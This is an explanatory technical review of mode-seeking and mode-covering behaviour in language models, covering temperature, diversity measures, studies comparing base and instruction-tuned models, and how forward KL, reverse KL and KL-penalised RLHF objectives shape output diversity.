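# Mode-Seeking and Mode-Covering Behaviour in Language Models: Why Instruction Tuning Concentrates Output on Likely Answers

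## How a language model spreads probability over possible answers

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It produces an answer by sampling one token at a time, so each answer is one draw from a distribution over many possible answers. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, usually spreads probability over many answers. Developers then train it further to follow requests, which is called instruction tuning, and the tuned model usually gives a few likely answers repeatedly.

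A mode is an answer, or a cluster of similar answers, with high probability compared with its alternatives. A mode-covering model gives probability to all the modes of its target distribution, even if that means giving some to poor answers between them. A mode-seeking model puts most of its probability on one or a few modes and little or none on the rest. Forward and reverse KL divergence, two measures of the mismatch between distributions, give these terms a precise meaning.

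### From one token to a whole answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate prediction with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Once "all" is in place, the model computes a fresh distribution for the next position, and there "the" has probability 0.77. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Longer answers work the same way. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on,

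p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A decoding method picks a token at each step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so it gives the same output every time for a given prompt. Jurafsky and Martin note that this output is generic and often repetitive. Random sampling picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. There are so many odd tokens that, although each is improbable, sampling picks one often enough to produce strange sentences.

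Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sharpen Without Search* that a correct answer can be more probable than any single incorrect one while most samples are still wrong. If the correct answer has probability 0.3 and seven incorrect ones have 0.1 each, the incorrect answers total 0.7, so about seven samples in ten will be wrong.

The single most probable text is a poor guide to what a model usually produces. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) illustrates this with strings of two letters, where all strings of a given length are equally likely. There are 1,024 strings of length ten. If they share half of the total probability and the empty string has one per cent, the empty string is still about twenty times as probable as any particular ten-letter string. This also happens in real models. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) found that for 46 of 1,000 prompts, the most probable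 output of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, was a placeholder meaning "no output". Most of these prompts were open-ended, with many good answers that each get a small share of the probability. For such prompts, it makes more sense to treat a mode as a cluster of similar answers than as one exact string.

### Temperature

Temperature, written τ, is the usual compromise between greedy decoding and plain random sampling. It raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) notes that τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, values below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and sampling becomes greedy decoding as τ approaches 0. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at temperature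 0.1. At temperature 10 it falls to 0.27, close to the 0.25 it would have if all four tokens were equally likely.

Sharpening a distribution means making its likely outcomes more likely. Karan and Du (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Sampling* that low-temperature sampling, which sharpens the distribution over each next token, does not give the distribution one gets by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power. For example, suppose the first token is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6, and each can be followed by two endings, which have equal probability after A but probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after B. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares and rescales the first-token probabilities regardless of what follows, so answers that begin with A get 0.308 of the probability. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the four complete answers gives them only 0.213, because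 A's probability is split evenly between two answers while most of B's goes to one. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues get the same two figures in their own two-token example. Low-temperature sampling therefore only roughly approximates sharpening the distribution over complete answers.

### The training stages

In pretraining, developers minimise cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token in the training text. This rewards the model for giving those tokens higher probability. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to chosen responses to chosen prompts, so it rewards the model for making those responses more probable.

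Preference training usually follows, in one of two forms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards responses that score highly on a reward model, a second network fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Many recipes then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards responses that pass a program's correctness check, mostly in mathematics and code.

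The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a convenient example because the institute released the data and intermediate models for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and further training to handle longer documents. The version that writes out its reasoning before answering then goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR. These later stages are small by comparison. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports about 2.3 million examples for SFT, 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues also applied RLVR directly to the base model, so researchers can study that stage without the other two.

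Some current models do not follow this order. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revision dated November 2026) describes recipes that return to SFT after a long run of reinforcement learning, and others that train several specialist models and distil them into one.

Lambert also notes that SFT adjusts the model token by token towards particular responses, while RLHF works on whole responses, using the signal that one is better than another. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning therefore rewards a model for producing high-scoring responses with high probability, regardless of how often such responses occur in any body of text. They add that this can be welcome. If an assistant is 90% sure that the answer to a question is yes,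 saying "probably" every time is better than saying "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth.

A base model also spreads some of its probability over text that doesn't answer the prompt. Lambert gives two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Some of the variety that tuning removes is irrelevant text, and any comparison of variety before and after tuning has to account for that.

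### Counting different answers

Suppose a model tells one of three jokes, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that two independent requests produce the same joke is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. This is the collision probability, which ecologists know as the Simpson index of species diversity. Its inverse, 1/0.38 or about 2.6, is the effective number of jokes, meaning how many equally likely jokes would repeat just as often. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divide a model's collision probability by that of its target, such as human answers to the same question. A ratio of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective choices as the target. They call ratios above 1 mode collapse and ratios below 1 over-dispersion.

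Entropy, the older measure, is the average of −ln p over the answers. For the three jokes it is 1.03, and its exponential gives another effective number, about 2.8. The two effective numbers differ because collision probability squares the probabilities, which gives more weight to the most common joke. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) groups such counts into one family, the Hill numbers, so neither is the "true" count, but the two kinds are not directly comparable. According to *Near-optimal algorithms for private estimation and sequential testing of collision probability* (2025), the number of samples needed to estimate entropy grows with the number of possible answers, whereas the number needed for collision probability does not, which is a practical advantage.

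Now lower the temperature to 0.5, treating each joke as one choice so that the difference between tokens and whole answers does not arise.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First joke | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Second joke | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Third joke | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Collision probability | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Effective number (1 ÷ collision probability) | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Entropy | 1.03 | 0.85 |
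| Effective number (exponential of entropy) | 2.8 | 2.3 |

All three jokes are still available, but a second request now repeats the first joke half the time.

### Wording and meaning

Long answers almost never match word for word, so researchers usually need to measure how similar they are. Skobelev and colleagues score the similarity of pairs of independent answers from 0 to 1 and average the scores. The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal. If the second and third jokes are one joke in two wordings and the measure counts them as the same, the collision probability at temperature 1 is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and the effective number is 2.0. The effective number falls as much as it did when the temperature was halved, with no change in the model.

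The Vendi score applies the same idea to entropy. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) measure the similarity of every pair among n sampled answers, put the similarities in an n-by-n matrix, divide it by n and take the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The score ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, when no two are at all similar. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) interprets a score of v as meaning that the sample is as diverse as v completely dissimilar items. For a large sample of the three jokes, treated as completely dissimilar, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the score is again 2.8.

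Two simpler measures are common. Distinct n-grams measures lexical diversity, or variety in wording, by counting the different runs of one to five words in a set of answers, usually with a correction because short texts repeat themselves less. Embedding distance measures semantic diversity, or variety in meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. The two scores can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories by the base and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 and found that the reasoning version's stories were more varied in wording but much more similar in meaning. The n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

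Embedding distance also has faults. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested measures of this type on collections of 10,000 items, varying one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them, or how far apart the categories lay. Average pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three tests. One reason may be that collections with different numbers of clusters can have the same average. Two equal clusters at distance 1 from each other have an average pairwise distance of about 0.5, and so do ten equal clusters at distance 0.55. A drop in average distance is therefore good evidence that answers have moved closer together, but weaker evidence about how many kinds of answer remain.

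### One prompt or many

All of these measures are computed on a set of answers, which can come from one prompt or from many. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They measured variety within a prompt by scoring each set of 16 and averaging the scores, and variety across prompts by scoring the first answer to every prompt as a single set. A model with one fixed joke per topic would score badly on the first measure and well on the second, while a model that opens every reply with the same pleasantries would score lower on both. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, adds a case that neither measure captures, in which a single response lists several perspectives and every repeat gives much the same list.

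Dhingra's main argument is that whether variety is good or bad depends on the task. Variety is necessary for brainstorming but not for naming the capital of France. For problems with checkable answers, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, and another has a 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, both score 50% on a single try. With 16 tries, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores nearly 100%. Variety therefore raises pass@k only where it leads to a correct answer, and a model can also raise its score by being right more often.

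Sampling temperature affects all of these numbers, but a low temperature is not enough to explain why tuned models repeat themselves. Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and still found much less variety within a prompt after RLHF than after SFT alone. Tuning does not always leave too little variety, however. On programming problems, Skobelev and colleagues measured collision ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 in four instruction-tuned models, so some repeated themselves more than human programmers do and others less. An explanation therefore needs to cover why tuned models so often behave as if training had sharpened their distribution, and when they do not.

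## What comparisons of released models show

Anyone who can query both a base model and a tuned one can give them the same prompt many times and compare the answers. Most of the early evidence came from such experiments. Developers have never released base versions of many commercial models, so researchers compare these with one another or with people.

### The text-davinci episode

An early and much-repeated account is *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a Conjecture blog post by a researcher who writes as janus. It compares davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a later model OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97. Rewording the prompt often changed the tuned model's top choice, usually to 33 or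 42, and the probability of that choice ranged from about 10% to 70%.

The post's other main example is the question "Are bugs real?" At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same answer every time, which was that there is no one answer. It assigned many of the tokens a probability above 99%. When janus changed words in the middle of an answer and let the model continue, the text usually returned to the same ending, sometimes word for word.

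Raising the temperature did not help. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they became incoherent. Once a model is very confident in one token, a higher temperature mostly shifts probability to nonsensical tokens. Suppose that one token has probability 0.99, ten sensible alternatives share 0.0095, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.0005. At temperature 1.9, the nonsensical tokens together get about 71% of the probability and the sensible alternatives only 6%.

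Some prompts avoided mode collapse. When the prompt imitated a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002 produced a flatter distribution of random numbers than davinci did. Collapse was most likely with questions and instructions, the formats closest to text-davinci-002's tuning data.

The post originally blamed RLHF, but janus later corrected it to say that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored seven out of seven. The best-known example of mode collapse attributed to RLHF therefore came from a model whose only fine-tuning was supervised. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, because the highly rated outputs came from earlier models and OpenAI did not say how it had trained those.

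Conjecture then repeated the test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that the preference for 97 was absent. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than that of the tuned models. This evidence was limited because the API returned probabilities for only some tokens, which made the entropies uncertain. The first version of the post also used davinci as the base model, although both tuned models descended from code-davinci-002. The post added code-davinci-002 after commenters pointed out the error, and OpenAI withdrew access to that model soon afterwards.

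One reader replied that next-token entropy was the wrong thing to measure. The reader recalled an earlier OpenAI experiment in which a model, trained too hard to produce positive text, ended every story at a wedding party. Such a model can have many options for each word and still always reach the same ending. A story with twenty points where either of two synonyms would fit has more than a million versions, all with the same plot. The reader had also found text-davinci-003's poems more alike than those of text-davinci-002, regardless of the entropies, and suggested comparing whole answers by embedding distance. The post's author had tried that and given up because the embeddings put similar answers far apart.

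I think the reply was right about the measure, but it offered only personal experience as evidence that RLHF had made matters worse.

### ChatGPT's jokes

In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT by asking for one joke per conversation, using ten different wordings of the request. Removing exact duplicates left 348 texts, and also ignoring differences in opening remarks and formatting left 128. After they grouped rewordings of the same pun, 25 jokes accounted for more than 90% of the total.

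The most frequent joke, in which a scarecrow wins an award for being "outstanding in his field", appeared 140 times. The top four made up about half of all jokes generated. Based on the counts for the top five alone, two requests would produce the same joke at least 7% of the time, so the effective number of jokes is below 15. All 25 were existing jokes that are easy to find online.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. It covers one early version of ChatGPT and does not compare it with a base model or with people, who also retell old jokes. However, it does show how much repetition can be missed by counting distinct texts.

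### One base model and four tuned versions

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, made a better-controlled comparison by keeping the base model fixed. They compared Llama 3.1, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe, after its SFT, DPO and final reinforcement learning stages.

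They first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The base models' most common answer was 7, which people also favour, and tuning greatly exaggerated that preference. Measured by a chi-squared statistic, the tuned models' distance from a uniform distribution was roughly ten times the base models' or more. Llama-Instruct was the furthest away and gave 7 most of the time, while the SFT version was the closest of the four.

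The result is different when a model writes ten numbers in one reply. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu versions then used the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Only about one in 650 random lists of ten would have no repeats, yet every tuned model's lists most often had none. The base model's lists most often had three, as random lists do. So the tuned models repeated numbers too often across separate replies, but too rarely within a single reply, where their output was slightly over-dispersed.

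West and Potts also had the models play games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent saw the model's probabilities for its next move and always played the move that beats the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the opponent searched whichever of seven hiding places the model was most likely to choose. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

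| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in both games, as it did at 8 billion parameters. In rock-paper-scissors it led the SFT version by only about six points at the larger size and four at the smaller. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, and in some rounds the 70-billion-parameter Llama-Instruct was almost certain to play a particular move. Because the opponent could see the model's probabilities, the scores measure how predictable each model was and are a weaker guide to how it would fare against a person.

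The last task was to write four-line poems. Three 70-billion-parameter models each wrote five poems on each of four topics, and people compared the poems in pairs for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. A base-model poem won for originality on all four topics but never for pleasantness. The overall favourite came from the base model on one topic, Llama-Instruct on one and the full Tülu model on two. Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (an average rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Four topics provide only weak evidence, but the results suggest why training on people's preferences might favour pleasant poems over original ones.

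Other pairs of base and tuned models mostly show the same pattern. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compared continuations of Reddit conversations and found the base model more varied in both wording and meaning in every pair. The pattern is less regular when models choose an answer and explain it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that, on multiple-choice questions, a tuned model could be more settled on its choice than its base model while using either more or less varied vocabulary in its explanations, depending on the model and the measure of vocabulary.

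### Essays written with a model's help

People who write with a model with repetitive output may produce work that is more alike. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested this with 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer completed three essays in random order: one alone, one with suggestions from davinci and one with suggestions from text-davinci-003. Writers accepted roughly 70% of the suggestions from each model, and each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

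Padmakumar and He had another model reduce each essay to its key points and then measured how much essays on the same topic overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 for those written with the base model, davinci, and 0.166 for those written with the tuned model, text-davinci-003. They also grouped similar key points and counted how many were unique. At one grouping threshold, the unique shares were 94%, 93% and 88% respectively. The tuned model's effect was statistically significant on both measures, but the base model's was not. The parts that the writers composed themselves stayed as varied as before, so the loss of variety came from the model's contributions.

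The effect is modest, at about 8% more overlap than in essays written alone. A strength of the design is that continuing a half-written essay suits a base model well. A weakness, which commenters had already pointed out in the Conjecture post, is that davinci is not the base model behind text-davinci-003. The two differ in pretraining as well as tuning, so the experiment cannot separate the effects.

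### How many different answers a model gives

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 tuned models on 1,100 prompts that should have many good answers, such as requests for a riddle or for a capital city in Africa. Each model answered each prompt ten times at temperature 1. A classifier then grouped answers that were so similar that someone who had seen one would gain little from seeing the other. The classifier agreed with human judgements on 79% of 100 test pairs.

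Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8 different answers out of ten, and GPT-4o 2.9. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers the paper prints. Eight of the paper's authors answered the same question and named eight different cars. On the 100 prompts they answered, this small group from one institution gave more varied answers than most of the models.

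Smaller models often gave more varied answers. Gemma 2 averaged 5.7 different answers at 2 billion parameters, 3.3 at 9 billion and 3.0 at 27 billion. But GPT-4o was slightly more varied than the smaller GPT-4o mini. The extra variety was also not always useful. Llama 3.2 1B was the most varied model, averaging 6.7 different answers, but it scored lower than Gemma 2 2B on a measure that also accounts for quality.

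Zhang and colleagues then kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time. With this method, three leading models gave answers about as varied as the human group's. The models could evidently produce the alternatives, but they rarely did so when each request was independent.

Zhang and colleagues point out that whether a model's consistency is a fault depends on whether it should behave like one adviser or like a population. One person asked the car question repeatedly will probably name the same car every time, while eight people will name several.

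### The same answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that using several models adds less variety than it would if each model repeated a different answer. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with ChatGPT, chose 100, and sampled 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models. They reported results for 25 of the models in detail. For each model and request, they averaged the embedding similarity between pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

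Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case. For each request, Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers, which came from about eight different models on average.

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers from 25 models in two dimensions and saw two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) disputed that description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They had a language model label what time was compared to in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. The river appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in 3%, while the rest were scattered over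 many rarer comparisons. If anything, the answers were more concentrated on one comparison than the two clusters implied, although time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried with newer models.

Their more serious objection concerns the baseline for the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that because they share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas,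 but the difference is much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

Neither paper measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so models that do it may be reflecting what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to measure this variety, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers.

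### Current models

Repetition has persisted in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on metaphors about twelve topics. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the earlier results.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoids the problem of interpreting embeddings by asking for a single word. The October 2026 version covers 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model received 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. Removing the one-word limit made little difference to most of the common answers, and "oak" still led 95% of the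 replies.

Unlike the work on metaphors, Parikh's study compares models with people. In 18 of 20 categories, the models' answers were more concentrated than those in published records of what people name when given a category. Word frequency does not explain this concentration. The leading answer averaged 63% of the total, but would have averaged 12% if models had picked among the observed answers in proportion to how common each word is in ordinary text. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 answers to the request for a vegetable.

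These percentages pool all the models, so they measure agreement between models more than variety within one. A model can answer differently from the others and still give the same answer every time. Claude Fable 5, for example, named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight attempts, and both answers are unusual for a language model.

To compare individual models, Parikh calculated, in bits, how surprising each one's answers would be to someone who knew only the other models' answers. Each extra bit means the answers are half as likely. Mainstream assistants from large US developers averaged 1.54 bits, while models that hobbyists or small companies had tuned lightly or given a persona averaged 2.50. Under greedy decoding, the most unusual models moved back towards the common answers, so much of the difference came from looser sampling.

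Change over time depends on the developer. OpenAI's models fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for one version of GPT-6.1, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen models also became more conventional. Claude models fell to 1.00, the lowest score in the study, with Opus 4.5, but rose again to 1.98 with Sonnet 5.5. After accounting for model size class, Parikh found no overall trend. Other measures suggest that variety is declining. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) cites one study in which different models' answers became more similar between 2023 and 2026, and another in which newer tuned models used less varied words and constructions.

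### Why released models are poor evidence about causes

These comparisons show that many tuned models repeat themselves, often more than people do, but they provide much weaker evidence about which part of training causes this.

Comparisons of released models are hard to interpret partly because developers keep training details secret. For months people discussed text-davinci-002 as an RLHF model because OpenAI had not clearly explained how it was made. Jiang and colleagues could list possible reasons for the similarity between models, such as shared data or training on one another's outputs, but could not test them without knowing what the developers had done. Even companies that release a model's weights often withhold the intermediate versions, so researchers cannot run the stage-by-stage experiments that could separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

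A comparison may also lack a suitable base model. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped them by meaning. All ten answers fell into one group on 28.5% of questions for the tuned Qwen3-14B, 5.5% for a tuned Llama model, and 1.0% for both a tuned Mistral model and Qwen3's base version. The paper concludes that alignment causes the loss of variety, since all three tuned models produced fewer groups per question than the Qwen3 base model. But only the tuned Qwen3 model was built on that base. The Llama and Mistral models also differ from it in size, architecture and pretraining data, so their results cannot isolate the effect of tuning. The figures do show that tuned models differ widely in how often all ten answers share a meaning, and that for some this is rare.

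The hardest problem is that no prompt is equally natural for both kinds of model. A tuned model is tuned to answer requests in a chat format, while a base model may continue the text and drift off the subject. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own comparison, which used a chat format for the tuned model but not for the base model. The grading model may have given the base model lower scores for its untidy format as well as its content.

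Giving a base model examples or a more detailed set-up improves its answers but can also change how varied they are. For this reason, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) left base models out of its main comparison of training stages and examined them separately. It found that some prompts made base models converge on particular metaphors, much as tuned models do. The variety of a base model's answers therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a gap between base and tuned models measured with one prompt may shrink with another.

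## What the training objectives ask for

Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve a numerical objective. If training ran to completion, the model would end up with the distribution over answers that scores best, so the shape of that distribution may partly explain repetitive output. Pretraining and SFT share one objective, while reinforcement learning uses another, and the two differ in how much they penalize a model for leaving an answer out.

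### Cross-entropy and forward KL

Let p be the target distribution, such as what people write after a given prompt, and let q be the model's distribution. Cross-entropy, the average of −ln q(y) over answers y drawn from the target, splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

Training the model cannot change H(p), the entropy of the target, so lowering the cross-entropy means lowering the second part, the forward KL. The forward KL is zero when the model matches the target exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

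Forward KL averages over the target's outputs. If a model gives zero probability to an answer that makes up 10% of the target, its forward KL is infinite. If it instead gives 10% of its probability to nonsense and divides the rest in the same proportions as the target, its forward KL is only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses this asymmetry to explain why pretrained models produce such varied text, including things no person would write. The loss rises sharply when a model leaves out something people say, but adding something they would never say raises it only by taking probability away from real text.

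Zucchet and Linderman (2026) quantify this effect in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. Suppose training has reached a point where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss. Scaling the weights of the model's last layer is equivalent to changing the temperature, so a small change in temperature would not lower the loss either. This requires the model's average entropy to equal its cross-entropy on the training data. Since cross-entropy is the target's entropy, H(p), plus the forward KL, the model's entropy must exceed the target's by exactly the forward KL that remains. Zucchet and Linderman checked the equality on OLMo 2 models of several sizes. It held closely after both pretraining and SFT, as long as they used the data on which each model had last been trained.

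A model that cannot quite match its target under cross-entropy training therefore ends up more spread out than that target. It can still become less varied than it was before fine-tuning. Entropy fell during SFT in the same experiments, which Zucchet and Linderman attribute to the low entropy of the fine-tuning data. This may be why text-davinci-002 repeated itself without any RLHF, since a model trained on a narrow set of examples with a mode-covering objective learns to reproduce that narrow set.

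### Reverse KL

Reverse KL swaps the two distributions:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]

The average is now taken over the model's outputs, which swaps the two penalties. The penalty for dropping an answer that makes up 10% of the target is 0.105 nats if the model keeps the other answers in proportion, while the penalty for producing text that never occurs in the target is infinite.

Suppose the target has two good answers with probability 0.49 each and a poor one between them with probability 0.02. The table compares three models and gives both divergences in nats.

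| Model | Probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Narrow | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Exact match | 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

Forward KL is lower for the uniform model than for the narrow one. The narrow model almost never gives the second good answer, which adds 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.02), or 1.57, to its divergence, and the negative term for the first answer brings the total down to 1.24. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow model, because the uniform one gives the poor answer a third of the time, which adds 0.33 × ln(0.33/0.02), or about 0.94, to its divergence. This is why textbooks describe forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking.

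The preference matters only when a model cannot match the target exactly, because an exact match scores best on both measures.

### Rewarding one answer at a time

The simplest form of reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, Σ π(y)R(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model being tuned gives answer y and R(y) is that answer's reward. This is a weighted average of rewards, so it cannot exceed the largest one. If a single answer has the highest reward, the average reaches that maximum only when the model gives that answer every time.

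Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text, the optimum would still be to give the same answer every time. If several answers tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them scores equally well, so the objective does not reward keeping more than one.

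In the discussion of janus's post on mode collapse, Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, identified the underlying limitation. A reward model scores a prompt and one completion, so its score cannot depend on what else the language model tends to say, though people's preferences often do. Suppose two jokes are equally funny, and each has a value of 1 when it is new and 0 when the listener has just heard it. Someone who asks for a joke twice gets an average total of 1.5 from a model that picks between them at random, but only 1 from a model that always tells the same joke. A reward model that scores each joke separately gives both models a total of 2. The same problem arises when someone asks for random numbers, because no single number is more random than another.

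*Explorative Modeling* (2026) formalizes this point for a different method of training generative models. When a loss scores each output regardless of how often the model produces it, the loss is linear in the model's probabilities, and the best solution puts all probability on a single output. Adding an entropy bonus turns that loss into a reverse KL, whose best solution is the full target distribution. The bonus has this effect because entropy depends on the whole distribution.

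### The optimum with a penalty

RLHF normally includes such a term. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength:

J(π) = Σ π(y)R(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The best distribution for this objective has an exact formula. A short proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, starts by defining a candidate:

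π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β ln [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this for R(y) in the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

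The penalty and the rearranged objective involve different reverse KL terms: the penalty measures the distance from the reference model, while the rearranged objective measures the distance from π*, the implicit target distribution of training.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, exp(R(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence for each answer, and π* is the posterior. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making this link literal by using a log-probability as the reward. If R(y) is the log-probability that a person would judge y acceptable and β is 1, then π* is the reference model's distribution conditional on an answer being acceptable. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight, and with no penalty the prior has no effect.

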